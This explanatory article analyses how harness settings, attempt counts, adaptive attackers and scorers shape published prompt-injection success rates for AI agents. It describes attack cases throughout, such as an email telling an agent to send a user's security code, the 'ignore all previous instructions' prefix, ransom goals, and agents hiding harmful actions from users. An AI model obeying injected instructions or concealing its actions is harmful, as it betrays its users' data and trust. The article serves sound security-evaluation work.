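# How Harness Configuration Shapes Reported Security Results for AI Agents

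## What an agent security score measures

An AI agent is a language model that acts through tools, such as a browser, a command line or an email account, over many steps. Much of what an agent reads comes from strangers, through sources such as web pages, incoming mail and shared documents. The model receives this content as text alongside the user's instructions and has no formal way to tell the two apart. In a prompt injection attack, the attacker exploits this by hiding instructions in content that the agent will read, so that the agent acts for the attacker.

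Agent security here means an agent's resistance to attack. Its skill at breaking into other systems is a separate subject with different tests. Researchers measure agent security by staging attacks against an agent, and they usually publish the percentage that succeed, called the attack success rate (ASR). The harness is everything around the model in such a test, including code and settings. Somebody has to choose each setting, often from several defensible options, and the choice can reverse a result. In *Setup Complete, Now You Are Compromised* (2026), the same model worked on a byte-identical code repository in two coding tools, and one setup caught an attack that the other let through.

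### One test, step by step

To test an assistant that has access to a mailbox, a tester builds a simulated mailbox and fills it with invented messages. One message has a gap where an outsider's text would naturally appear, and the attack code fills the gap with an instruction to send the user's Facebook security code to a given address before doing anything else. *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) contains tests of roughly this kind.

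The user makes a harmless request for the agent to summarise their inbox. The agent framework, the program that runs the model, sends the model this request, a system prompt (standing instructions from whoever set up the agent) and a description of each available tool. The model replies with a tool call to read the mail. The framework executes the call on the simulated mailbox and returns the text of the messages, including the planted one.

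The model may then write the summary and ignore the planted instruction, warn the user about it, or look up the security code and call the tool that sends mail. The framework runs each tool call the model makes and returns the result, until the model gives a final answer or reaches a limit. The scorer then compares the mailbox before and after the run. It records a 1 if a message containing the code went to the attacker's address, and a 0 otherwise. A second check records whether the user got a correct summary.

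One complete pass of this kind is called a rollout. The user task, the environment and the attacker's goal together form a scenario. The two checks are independent, since the agent can deliver a good summary and leak the code in the same rollout. The scoring rules in *Understanding and Mitigating Cross-Session Attacks via Persistent Artifacts in Agent Skill Composition* (2026) explicitly allow one run to count as a success for both the user and the attacker.

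A verdict of 0 is less informative than a verdict of 1. The agent may have recognised the attack, but it may also have skipped the poisoned email, mistyped the address or crashed halfway.

### The parts of a harness

The inbox test needed an agent framework, a set of tools, an environment for the tools to act on, code to plant the attack, and a scorer. Many tests add safeguards, such as a classifier that screens tool results before the model sees them. A configuration is one set of values for all the settings in these parts.

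The agent framework is the least visible part of the system and handles the most tasks. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (Shahriar, Rahman et al., 2025) divides its cycle into eight stages: perceiving the request, retrieving stored information, reasoning, planning, selecting an action, executing it, observing the result, and reflecting on the output. Simple agents skip some of these. For agents that use a web browser, *Harness Matters* (Wu, Chen et al., 2026) reduces the cycle to four stages: interpreting the goal, perceiving the page, planning, and acting. It examines 68 open-source projects on GitHub and shows how differently developers build each stage. In 85% of the projects, a language model first rewrites the user's request into a structured goal, while the rest forward the request as typed. About two thirds give the model a text version of the page, and about 40% supply screenshots or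 rendered layouts, with some doing both. In 73%, a single loop does all the planning, and the others divide the work among several roles.

Developers made most of these choices for speed or reliability, but they also affect security. For example, the perception stage determines whether the model receives page text that is hidden from human visitors. A model can therefore look resistant to hidden instructions because the framework removed them.

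Terminology varies across papers. Wu and colleagues use "harness" to mean only the agent framework, which Shahriar and colleagues call a "scaffold". The wider sense of "harness", which also includes the attack code and scorer, is more useful for interpreting published scores because those parts affect the scores too.

### Three test suites

AgentDojo places the agent in one of four simulated settings: an office suite with email, calendar and cloud drive, a Slack workspace, a travel agency, or a bank. Debenedetti and colleagues wrote 97 user tasks and 27 attacker goals, then paired them within each setting to get 629 cases. The suite has since grown to over 900 combinations, according to *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026). The attacker may want the agent to pass a phishing link to a colleague, book the most expensive hotel in Paris, or send away as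 much money as possible. Each goal has a function, written in ordinary code, that scores the result by inspecting the state of the environment. The designers rejected a language model as judge because an injection that hijacks the agent might also hijack the judge. *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (2026) ran the suite on 13 models from six providers.

Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2024) covered more kinds of attack in *Agent Security Bench (ASB)*, which has ten specialist agents, among them a system administrator and an e-commerce manager, and 400 attacker tools. The attacker tries to make the agent call one of those tools by planting an instruction in the user's prompt, a tool's response, the agent's memory or the system prompt. The attack succeeds if the agent makes the call. As Bounite and Iklassov (2026) explain in *Attributing Security Outcomes in LLM-Agent Evaluations*,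 the attacker's tool is a stand-in that returns a fixed text. The scorer looks for that text in the transcript, so an attack can succeed without causing real harm. Averaged over the 13 models in the original paper, the attack success rate (ASR) ranged from 7.92% for memory poisoning to 84.30% for a mixture of attacks, so a model's ASB score is incomplete without the type of attack.

*InjecAgent* (Zhan, Liang and colleagues, 2024) tests a shorter stretch of behaviour, using 1,054 cases that combine 17 user requests with 62 attacker instructions. In one case, the user asks for reviews of a dentist, and one of the reviews is an instruction to book an appointment. Each test begins after a tool has returned the poisoned text, so the agent does not have to find it. An attack that does direct harm succeeds if the agent's next action is the harmful tool call. A data theft attack succeeds if the agent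 fetches the private data and then sends it to the attacker, with GPT-4 generating the tool's reply to the first step.

In AgentDojo, an attack usually succeeds if it changes the simulated environment. In ASB, success is judged by a tool call, and in InjecAgent by the agent's next one or two actions after it encounters the injected instruction. All three benchmarks report the result as an attack success rate (ASR).

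### The attack success rate

Write M for the model, A for a set of N attack cases (each a scenario plus the attacker's text), C for the configuration and S for the scorer. Running case a produces a rollout, and S turns that rollout into a 1 or a 0. The attack success rate is the average:

ASR(M, A, C, S) = (1/N) × Σ S(rollout(M, C, a)), summed over every case a in A

Strictly speaking, the scorer is part of the harness. It has its own letter because a team can save its rollouts and rescore them under a different rule without rerunning the model.

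A headline such as "GPT-4: 24%" specifies M but not the other three. The figure comes from InjecAgent (Zhan et al.), which attributes it more specifically to GPT-4 under ReAct, a style of prompting in which the model alternates written reasoning with tool calls. A reader who wants to reproduce the figure needs two more facts. It applies to the plain version of the attacks, and the rate rose to 47% when each attack began with a sentence telling the agent to ignore all previous instructions. It also excludes rollouts with malformed model output, so the denominator is smaller than 1,054. Both choices are sensible and the paper states them, but a table that lists only models and percentages omits them.

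*HarnessSafe* (2026), which ran 328 cases on seven agent harnesses, concluded that neither the model's name nor the harness's name is enough to describe a result. *SoK* (2026), a review of security in multi-agent systems, found that studies use the term "attack success rate" (ASR) for different units and success conditions, and it advises authors to write "per-message ASR" or "per-run ASR" instead. If an agent receives five malicious messages in one run and obeys one of them, the per-message rate is 20% and the per-run rate is 100%.

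### Attempts and repeat runs

If a paper reports ten rollouts per scenario, the attacker may have had ten attempts, with the scenario counted as a successful attack if any of them worked. Or the team may have run the same test ten times to measure noise, then averaged the results. Identical runs can end differently because language models often generate text partly at random.

The two readings give very different numbers. If the attacker succeeds in one rollout out of ten, the scenario contributes 100% under the first reading, which counts any success as a loss, and 10% under the second, which averages over rollouts. More attempts can only raise the first score or leave it unchanged, while more repeat runs make the second score more precise without systematically raising or lowering it.

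Published papers use words like "attempt" loosely. *DUMA-Bench* (2026) divides successful attacks by the "total number of attempts", where an attempt is one test episode, and separately uses repeated trials to measure reliability. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) uses "attempts (epochs)" for reruns that reduce variance, and then discusses pass@10, which counts a task as solved if any of ten tries succeeds. *SkillSafetyBench* (2026) unambiguously reports repeat runs, having run 60 of its 155 cases two more times to check whether the number of successful attacks held steady. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) observes that agent scores too often rest on a single run, and that papers rarely give the number of runs.

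### Why security needs a second number

An agent that does nothing is perfectly secure, so careful studies report security together with utility, the share of legitimate tasks that the agent completes. AgentDojo measures utility with no attack present and again under attack, when the agent has to finish the user's task without any harmful side effect.

ASB shows how ranking agents by attack success rate (ASR) alone can mislead. Of the 13 models that Zhang and colleagues tested, Mixtral-8x7B had the lowest average ASR, 19.01%, but completed none of its ordinary tasks. Claude 3.5 Sonnet completed all of them and had an ASR of 56.44%. Debenedetti and colleagues also found in 2024 that more capable models tended to be easier to attack. They suggested that weak models often fail to carry out the attacker's task even when they try to follow the injected instructions.

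Zhang and colleagues combine the two quantities by multiplying utility without attack by (1 − ASR). The product penalises idle agents, but it doesn't show whether a low score comes from poor utility or from successful attacks. An agent that completes half its tasks and resists every attack scores 50%. So does an agent that completes every task but falls for half the attacks, though few people choosing an agent for a bank would consider the two equal.

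Wu and colleagues go further and build the correction into the security score. For each attack, they construct a twin task that requires the same clicks and typing but has no malicious element. They credit the agent with a defence only if it can complete the twin. This method is better, but it requires additional rollouts and a twin for every attack.

Utility matters just as much when judging safeguards. On ASB, Bounite and Iklassov tested a safeguard that wraps the user's task in a warning to ignore other commands. It cut the attack success rate against Llama-3.1-8B by more than 20 points, but the share of legitimate tasks completed fell from 50.5% to 17.0%.

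### Researcher degrees of freedom

Psychology has faced the same wider problem. Psychologists conventionally treat a finding as statistically significant if chance alone would produce one at least as strong no more than 5% of the time. *False-Positive Psychology* (Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn, 2011) showed that undisclosed flexibility in collecting and analysing data makes false findings far more common than that. It uses the term "researcher degrees of freedom" for the choices left open to researchers.

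Simmons and colleagues used random data with no effect in it to simulate a researcher with four common freedoms: choosing between two outcome measures or their average, adding ten participants per group if the first twenty in each showed no effect, adjusting for gender or not, and dropping one of three experimental conditions or not. Each freedom alone produced a false finding in 8% to 13% of samples, and all four together did so in 61%. The team also ran a real experiment. Using legitimate statistics and reporting them truthfully, they found that students who heard the Beatles' "When I'm Sixty-Four" were nearly a year and a half younger, by date of birth, than students who heard another song.

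This can happen without anyone cheating. Simmons and colleagues attribute it to ambiguity about the right choice combined with the desire for a result. Gelman and Loken (2013) point out in *The garden of forking paths* that a researcher who runs only one analysis can still have the problem if different data would have led to a different, equally reasonable analysis. A security team is in this position if it re-examines its scorer when a model's ASR is surprisingly high but leaves the scorer alone when the figure looks right.

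The analogy has limits. Agent tests seldom depend on a significance threshold, and prompt injection is known to work, so the danger is less that a paper reports a nonexistent effect than that its percentage differs from what another reasonable team would have reported. Incentives also differ, since the developer of a safeguard wants a low ASR and the inventor of an attack wants a high one. In many cases, nobody chooses the setting. Bounite and Iklassov point out that a harness can inherit one, such as the order in which the model sees its tools, from a software library's defaults.

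Remedies in psychology include preregistration (publishing the design and planned analysis before seeing the results) and multiverse analysis (reporting the result under every reasonable combination of choices). In agent security, the choices fall into five groups.

| Group of settings | What a team has to decide |
|---|---|
| The attacker | How many attempts per scenario; whether the attack texts stay fixed or an adaptive attacker revises them in response to the agent |
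| Agent framework, tools and environment | How web pages and tool results reach the model; which tools the agent has; how realistic the surroundings are |
| Instructions and safeguards | The system prompt; how much reasoning the model does before it acts; which protections are active |
| Noise and unrecorded settings | How many repeat runs; random seeds; the order of tools in a list; the server that runs the model |
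| Success criterion | Whether an attempted action counts or only a completed one; whether code or a language model decides; what to do with runs that broke down |

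## How many attempts the attacker gets, and which attacks are used

The team running a test decides how many times the attacker may try each scenario and where the attack texts come from. Either decision can make the same model's ASR several times higher.

ASR at k is the share of scenarios in which at least one of k attempts succeeds. An attempt can be a rerun of the same text, a different text from a list, or a new version that the attacker wrote after seeing the last one fail. Papers use "k" for all three, and occasionally use it instead to measure whether an attack works repeatedly. In *The Great Pretender* (2026), a study of jailbreaks (attacks that get a model to answer requests it should refuse), a higher k is a stricter test of this, so the ASR falls as k grows.

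### From one attempt to many

Suppose that each attempt on a scenario succeeds with probability p, independently of the others. The attacker fails k times in a row with probability (1 − p)^k, so the chance of at least one success is:

1 − (1 − p)^k

If p is the same in every scenario, this is also the ASR at k. With p = 1%, the ASR is 9.6% at k = 10 and 63% at k = 100. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) use the formula to show that 90 attempts raise a 1% success rate to about 60%, even though no single attempt becomes more effective. They add that the formula may not describe adaptive attacks or requests that differ in difficulty.

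Scenarios nearly always differ in difficulty. If p_i is the chance of success per attempt in scenario i, and there are N scenarios, then:

ASR at k = (1/N) × Σ [1 − (1 − p_i)^k], summed over every scenario i

If half the scenarios in a test have p = 2% and no attack ever works in the other half, a single attempt still succeeds 1% of the time on average. But 100 attempts succeed at least once in only 43% of scenarios.

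| Odds per attempt | k = 1 | k = 10 | k = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% in every scenario | 1% | 9.6% | 63% |
| 2% in half the scenarios, 0% in the rest | 1% | 9.1% | 43% |
| 100% in one scenario out of 100, 0% in the rest | 1% | 1% | 1% |

The top and bottom rows are the two extremes. For a given average p, ASR at k is highest when all scenarios have equal odds, because each extra point of p adds less to 1 − (1 − p)^k than the point before it. It is lowest when every scenario breaks either always or never, in which case it equals the one-attempt rate. A one-attempt rate of 1% is therefore compatible with anything from 1% to 63% at 100 attempts, and converting one figure into the other requires knowing how the odds vary between scenarios.

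In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) put 100 harmful prompts to a model at several temperatures (the setting that controls how random the generated text is). The average one-attempt ASR barely moved except at the highest temperatures, but the odds for individual prompts, which have to be 0 or 1 when a model is fully deterministic, spread out over the values in between. By the formula above, that spread raises the ASR at k, which a one-attempt test would miss. The paper likens comparing a one-attempt rate with a best-of-many rate to judging two medical treatments by the two-year survival rate of one and the three-year survival rate of the other.

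The number of attempts can also change which attack ranks higher. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared two jailbreak methods on GPT-4.1-mini. A method that makes random changes to the text did worse than a more sophisticated one at a single attempt, but had overtaken it by the fifteenth. Nguyen and colleagues found a larger reversal on the model Vicuna. An attack that repeatedly rewrites the request led a fictional-story attack by 32 percentage points when the rewriting attack was allowed up to 25 responses and the story attack was allowed one. When both were allowed five, the rewriting attack trailed by 50 points. That change also cut the number of separate searches the rewriting attack could run, so the response limit may not explain the whole reversal.

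### The curve for Claude Opus 4.5

Gray Swan, a security company that runs public attack competitions, tested Claude Opus 4.5 with attacks that expert red-teamers (people who attack a system to test it) had refined in one of those competitions. It picked attacks that had worked on several models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for the model charts the attack success rate after 1, 10 and 100 attempts. The software developer Simon Willison transcribed the rates as 4.7%, 33.6% and 63.0%, and The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives the same figures.

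If every scenario had the same odds of being broken on each attempt, the success rate would have been about 38% at 10 attempts and 99% at 100. The first figure is a little too high and the second is far too high. A model in which 63% of the scenarios have a 7.5% chance of being broken per attempt, and the rest never break, fits much better.

| | k = 1 | k = 10 | k = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published result for Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 33.6% | 63.0% |
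| Equal odds in every scenario | 4.7% | 38.2% | 99.2% |
| 7.5% in 63% of scenarios, 0% in the rest | 4.7% | 34.0% | 63.0% |

Other models could also fit the three data points, so the fit doesn't prove that 37% of the scenarios are safe. Feng and colleagues model the probability that an attempt succeeds with a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. In their model, once the number of attempts k is large, the share of unbroken scenarios shrinks in proportion to k^(−α), with α estimated from the data. Every tenfold increase in attempts then breaks the same fraction of the remaining scenarios. For Opus 4.5, the unbroken share fell from 66.4% at 10 attempts to 37.0% at 100. Another fall by the same factor would leave about 21% unbroken at 1,000 attempts, an ASR of 79%, while the mixture in the table would still give 63%.

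Extrapolation is more accurate from a full log than from three published points. Feng and colleagues used 100 attempts per request to predict the ASR at 1,000, with an average error of 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for a simpler baseline. They stress that a fitted α applies only to one set of requests and one combination of attacker, model and judge. An agent test would therefore need its own estimate.

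The number of attempts also affects how far apart two models look. In Willison's transcription, the attack success rate against Gemini 3 Pro was 12.5% at one attempt and 92.0% at 100. That was 2.7 times the rate against Opus 4.5 at one attempt, but only 1.5 times at 100.

The same system card has a clearer example of why a one-attempt success rate can't be converted into a rate for many attempts. With one attempt, an adaptive attacker succeeded against Opus 4.5, in its standard thinking mode and without added safeguards, 0.7% of the time in coding tasks and 0.71% in graphical desktop tasks. With 200 attempts, the rates were 17.5% and 28.6%. These last two percentages are consistent with small samples (7 of 40 and 4 of 14, for example), so the gap between them could partly be due to chance.

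A reader quoting the 4.7% curve should also name the type of attack. Anthropic charts indirect prompt injection separately from a wider set that also includes jailbreaks and direct attacks by the user, and attacks in the wider set succeeded more often against every model.

### One test, two headlines

In the 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic reports the results of a coding test both per attempt and per scenario. Gray Swan trained its automated attack tool, Shade, on 40 coding scenarios against earlier Claude models, then ran it unchanged on newer models in the same scenarios, with 200 attempts at each scenario. Without the probes that screen tool results for injected instructions, 9.26% of the attempts on Fable 5.1 succeeded, and at least one attempt succeeded in 31 of the 40 scenarios (77.5%).

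Both figures come from the same set of rollouts. The attempt-level rate, 9.26%, is the chance that one of these attacks works if it reaches the agent once, which is useful for estimating how many agents a mass mailing would compromise. The scenario-level rate, 77.5%, is the attack success rate (ASR) at 200 attempts. It matters to someone defending a single target that an attacker can try repeatedly.

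The headline figure of 9.26% is an average across 31 scenarios where attacks succeeded, at a mean rate of about 12% per attempt, and nine where all 200 attempts failed. If every scenario had a 9.26% success rate per attempt, the chance of any given one surviving 200 attempts would be about four in a billion.

Counting successful attempts can rank models differently from counting the scenarios in which an attack succeeded. In Anthropic's desktop tests, two attempts out of 2,800 succeeded against Fable 5.1, in two scenarios. Five succeeded against Claude Opus 5, all in one scenario. Fable 5.1 therefore ranks first by attempts but second by scenarios. A league table would have to list one model first, even though Anthropic treats the difference in attempts as noise, which is surely right at such low counts.

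The coding result is reported for Fable 5.1, but an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, handled 95% of the requests that got a valid response. Anthropic's system can pass a request to Opus 4.8 when a classifier detects cybersecurity content. Fable 5.1 answered 369 requests itself, and none of the attacks on those succeeded. The 9.26% figure therefore fairly describes what a customer would have encountered, but it is a poor measure of Fable 5.1 itself.

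Other tests use other denominators. For a browser test in 2025, Anthropic reported an ASR of 8.0% for Opus 4.5 without safeguards, and noted in a caption that an adaptive attacker had 100 attempts per environment. The 8.0% is the share of successful attacks among those the model encountered, so it is an attempt-level rate and not an ASR at 100, as the caption might suggest. Counting only encountered attacks sensibly leaves out rollouts in which the agent never opened the poisoned page, but it gives each model its own denominator.

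Few developers publish enough detail for readers to tell these rates apart. When VentureBeat compared developers' disclosures about Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3, only Anthropic had published success rates by number of attempts.

### Estimating ASR at k from a log

A team that logs n attempts on each scenario can calculate the ASR for every k up to n without running anything more. If c of the n attempts succeeded, the estimate for that scenario is:

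1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a, and it is zero if b is larger than a. C(n, k) counts every group of k attempts in the log, and C(n − c, k) counts the groups that contain only failures. Dividing the second count by the first gives the chance that k attempts drawn at random all fail. Averaging the estimates over all scenarios gives the ASR at k.

If a scenario has one success in ten attempts and k is 5, half of all possible groups of five attempts include the success, so the counting formula gives an estimate of 50%. The shortcut of putting the observed rate of 10% into 1 − (1 − p)^k gives only 41%. The shortcut is too low on average for the same reason that uneven odds lower the ASR at k: the observed rate scatters around the true one, and the curve flattens as p rises. The counting formula is unbiased, so its average over many repetitions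 of the test equals the true value.

*DUMA-Bench* uses the same formula from the defender's side. It counts the runs in which the agent stayed secure and estimates the probability that k runs in a row would all be secure. Subtracting that probability from 1 gives the ASR at k.

The formula requires the attempts to be interchangeable, which they aren't when the attacker is adaptive. Attempt 150 may succeed because of what the attacker learned from the previous 149. If a random group of ten includes attempt 150, the estimate for a ten-attempt attacker wrongly includes the benefit of all that learning. The team instead has to keep the attempts in order and count the share of scenarios broken within the first k attempts. To find out how much luck affected the result, it has to restart the attacker from scratch and repeat the whole campaign, which is expensive.

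Stopping at the first success causes a different error. Many attack programs do this to save money, so their logs contain at most one success per scenario, always on the last attempt. Suppose each attempt has a 50% chance of success. Half of the logs then end after one attempt with a success rate of 100%, a quarter end after two with a rate of 50%, and so on. These rates average 69%. The remedy is again to count the scenarios broken by attempt k, which gives a valid figure for any k within the budget.

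A log can also contain fewer attempts than it appears to. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026), another jailbreak study, reports finding that the stored responses in one arm of its experiment were a single attempt repeated many times. The responses looked normal on inspection because each had really come from the model. The remedy was to set the temperature to 1.0 in both arms and rerun the entire experiment. The paper recommends a one-line check that divides the number of distinct responses to each request by the number of attempts, which should give a result near 1.

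Scoring errors also accumulate with k. A judge that wrongly reports success in 1% of harmless rollouts barely changes a one-attempt rate, but over 100 attempts it would mark 63% of secure scenarios as broken. Nguyen and colleagues saw a similar effect when they gave Llama 2 50 plainly worded harmful requests, 100 times each, without using any attack. No request had counted as a success with a single response, but with 100 responses, a check for refusal phrases counted all 50 requests as successes and a language model judge counted 25. The responses included incoherent and unrelated text. AgentDojo's code-based checks are less prone to this problem than a judge, though errors from a bug in a check would accumulate in the same way.

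### Fixed attack sets and adaptive attackers

Many test suites come with a fixed set of attack texts, which makes a test easy to repeat and exposes every model to the same attacks. But developers can train models against published texts, and people wrote those texts with earlier models in mind.

In *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* (January 2025), the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) measured how much the choice of attacks matters for AgentDojo. The target was an agent running on the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which resisted the known attacks far better than its predecessor. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then organised a red-teaming exercise to write attacks specifically for this model. The red-teamers worked with a random subset of the user tasks in AgentDojo's office suite, and CAISI measured success on tasks it had held back. The strongest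 existing attack succeeded 11% of the time and the strongest new one 81%.

Testing on held-back tasks showed that the new attacks did not work only on the tasks their writers had seen. CAISI then ran the attacks in AgentDojo's other three settings, where they also worked. An evaluator who had used only the old attacks would have reported that the upgrade made the model much safer, which was true for those attacks.

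CAISI tested repeated attempts separately, using five attacker goals that ranged from sending a harmless email to a stranger to copying the user's largest files, deleting the originals and demanding a ransom. The average success rate was 57% with one attempt and 80% with 25. The text of each attack stayed the same, so the increase came entirely from randomness in the agent's behaviour. If every case had had a 57% chance of success on each attempt, 25 attempts would have raised the rate to nearly 100%, so the agent must have resisted some of these attacks almost every time. Success also varied widely between goals. Attempts to run a malicious script, one of the most damaging goals, often succeeded, while attempts to steal large amounts of data seldom did.

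*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, October 2025) makes the same point about defences. It tests 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection, most of which had an ASR near zero in their original evaluations. The defences include adding warnings to the prompt, retraining the model, placing a detector in front of it, and hiding a test in the process. For each defence, Nasr and colleagues chose the attack method they thought most likely to beat it. Their automated methods all repeatedly generate candidate attacks, try them on the defended system, and use the scores to produce better candidates. They also held a competition for human attackers with more than 500 participants.

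Most of the 12 defences had an ASR above 90%. Two prompt-based defences had let through as few as 1% of AgentDojo's fixed attacks, but the adaptive search raised the ASR above 95% for both. For a model trained to resist injections, the ASR rose from 2% to 96%. The most resistant of the four detectors still let 71% through. MELON runs the agent a second time with a substitute task and looks for tool calls that appear in both runs. The search beat it 76% of the time without any knowledge of how it works, and 95% of the time with full knowledge.

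These percentages are not forecasts, because Nasr and colleagues deliberately gave their attackers ample computing power to test whether a defence could be broken, regardless of how much computation that took. They also used each defence's own test suite, and warn that results for different defences are not comparable. Withstanding an automated attacker is only weak evidence that a defence is secure. On a subset of scenarios where the automated search succeeded 69% of the time, the human participants collectively succeeded every time.

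Developers' own testing has since moved in this direction. Anthropic's system cards for Opus 4.5 and Fable 5.1 both cite the paper as a warning against relying on fixed attack sets, and both report results from Shade, an adaptive attacker. The newer card also covers an improved version of Shade, which Gray Swan trained for longer and on more varied attacks, then ran on the same 40 coding scenarios with the same 200 attempts.

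| Model, with thinking and without probes | Earlier Shade: attempts | Earlier Shade: scenarios | Stronger Shade: attempts | Stronger Shade: scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9.26% | 31 of 40 | 56.87% | 38 of 40 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.68% | 27 of 40 | 90.93% | 40 of 40 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.3% | 7 of 40 | 19.47% | 36 of 40 |

Opus 5 looked more than three times as secure as Fable 5.1 under the earlier attacker, and clearly less secure under the stronger one. Part of this reversal comes from the rerouting, since every successful attack in Fable 5.1's second test came through Opus 4.8. Rerouting doesn't explain the rise for Sonnet 5, because none of its requests went to another model in the first test. "Adaptive" is evidently an incomplete description of an attacker, since it leaves out how long the attacker trained, on what, and against which models.

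The scenario column also no longer separates the three models well under the stronger attacker. Their counts are 36, 38 and 40 out of 40, while their attempt-level rates range from 19% to 91%. The scenario-level rates would spread out again at a smaller k.

### Attacks built on one model and replayed on another

Training an attacker against every new model takes a lot of resources, so teams often collect attacks that worked on one model and replay them on others. The results then depend on which model the attacks came from. The best evidence on this comes from Gray Swan's 2026 competition.

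*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a three-week public contest with 464 participants, 13 models, 41 scenarios and a $40,000 prize pool. In 18 scenarios the agent used tools such as a shop's or a hospital's systems, in 15 it worked on code, and in 8 it operated a graphical interface. Each scenario began partway through a conversation and had one gap for the participant to fill, such as in an email or a code comment. A successful attack had to make the agent carry out a specified harmful action and leave no sign of it in its final message to the user. In most scenarios code checked the action, and a language model judged the concealment.

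The organisers tried to keep the comparison fair. They showed participants the models under random aliases, so that attackers could not concentrate on well-known models, and most models drew between 130 and 160 attackers. Thinking was off for all but three models. The organisers also asked vendors to switch off any filters around the model.

Participants made about 272,000 attempts, of which 8,648 (3.2%) succeeded. Success rates ranged from 0.5% of attempts against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Attempts include every rough draft, since a participant could try an attack, look at the agent's response and then decide whether to submit the attempt for judging. The overall success rate for submissions was 12.8%, and a report could call either this or the 3.2% the attack success rate. Excluding the four scenarios from a trial round, participants broke Opus 4.5 in 13 of 37 scenarios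 (35%) and Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37.

Dziemian and colleagues then replayed 2,679 of the successful attacks on every model. Attacks transferred well from strong models to weak ones and badly in the other direction. The 44 attacks that had beaten Opus 4.5 succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time on each of the other models. Attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL 235B, one of the weaker models, never succeeded on Opus 4.5.

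Opus 4.5's score on borrowed attacks therefore depends on which model the attacks came from. Attacks from Qwen3 VL would have given a success rate of 0%, those from GPT-5, GPT-5.1 or Grok 4 between 1% and 5%, and those from Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from the same family, more than 10%. The whole collection gave 2.5%, but most of its attacks came from weaker models, because people had broken those more often. A collection with equal numbers from each source would have given a different figure. Gemini 2.5 Pro was by far the weakest model in the live contest, but it did better than two others on the replayed attacks.

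A set of replayed attacks is also less varied than its size suggests. Dziemian and colleagues found a family of 63 nearly identical attacks, all from one participant, that worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. If a model's developer has trained against that family, dozens of attempts fail for the same reason.

Gray Swan maintains a benchmark built from these competitions and releases new editions as the attacks evolve. For the edition that Anthropic used for Fable 5.1, Gray Swan selected 1,804 attacks that transferred well, covering 37 scenarios. The ASR for Fable 5.1 was 0.1% at one attempt, 0.7% at 10 and 1.0% at 15. The best model from another developer, Gemini 3.7 Flash, reached 9.2% at 15 attempts, and most of the others fell between 24% and 53%. Anthropic leaves out models that participants had targeted in the competitions, because attacks written for a particular model put it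 at a disadvantage in the comparison.

Replayed and trained attacks can produce very different success rates. On this benchmark, which replays a large, recent and carefully chosen collection of attacks, Opus 4.8 stood in for Fable 5.1 in 1,653 rollouts, most of them in coding scenarios, and one attack succeeded (0.06%). Opus 4.8 also stood in for Fable 5.1 in the first Shade coding test, where the attacker had practised on the test, and 9.77% of attempts succeeded. The scenarios differ, so the attacks may not account for the whole gap.

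### How many tries a real attacker gets

A serious objection to these large values of k is that real attackers rarely get 200 tries at a target they know. Anthropic makes this argument about its own Shade results, saying that an outsider usually can't see how the target has set up its agent and that repeated attempts raise the risk of detection. Participants in the Gray Swan contest could read the conversation up to the point of attack and knew which tool call they had to trigger. Dziemian and colleagues therefore call their rates an upper bound on what a single injected text can do, and caution against reading them as the frequency of real-world attacks.

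The objection is right about attempts on the live target, but an attacker can practise elsewhere. Anyone can rent access to most commercial models, build a rough copy of the target and make 199 failed attempts in private. When Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks on the same Claude and GPT models they had first beaten, at least half worked again. The attacker still has to guess the details of the real setup, but CAISI's results suggest that a rough guess can be enough, since attacks written for an office suite also worked on a travel agency and a bank.

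An attacker may also have no particular target. As Anthropic points out, the same email can go to a thousand inboxes. If it works on 1% of the agents that read it, it compromises ten of them on average, even though each agent sees only one attempt. A low attempt-level rate is therefore little reassurance to a company that runs agents at that scale.

Large numbers of failed attempts are weaker evidence of security than they seem. Willison (2026) discussed a public challenge in which some 6,000 prompt injection attempts had failed. If those attempts were independent and all of one kind, the success rate for that kind of attack would be below about 0.05% with 95% confidence. Willison warned that the failures did not guarantee that a more sophisticated attacker would fail too, and still advised against deploying an agent wherever an injection could do irreversible damage.

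The appropriate k therefore depends on the deployment. A support mailbox that accepts messages from anyone gives an attacker nearly unlimited attempts, unless someone is watching for repeated failures. An agent that reads one contract from a known supplier gives the attacker a single attempt, though the attacker may have rehearsed it.

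## The agent framework, the tools and the environment

A malicious sentence on a web page takes effect only if the agent framework passes it to the model, the model acts on it, and the framework carries out the action. Frameworks handle the first and last steps so differently that attacks on the same model can mostly fail in one framework and mostly succeed in another.

Suppose a user asks an agent to fill in a job application, and an attacker has added a field for a credit card number at the end of the form. One framework first rewrites the request as a detailed goal that includes a rule against giving out sensitive information. Another cuts the page down to the parts that look relevant before the model sees it. A third has one model read the page and write a plan, which a second model follows without seeing the user's original request. Once a model decides to fill in the field, the framework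 enters the number, often without any further check.

### Six frameworks and seven models

Wu and colleagues ran 505 attack tasks on six web-agent frameworks, each paired with seven models, which gave 21,210 results. In 160 tasks, the user makes a harmful request, such as posting a biased statement on a forum. In 158, the web page contains an injected instruction, and in 187 it has a deceptive design, such as a fake pop-up or a pre-ticked download box. The injected instructions and deceptive designs are meant to make the agent disclose private information, download a suspicious file or grant a permission such as camera access. Every framework ran with its recommended settings, and scripts on the test pages recorded what the agent clicked and typed.

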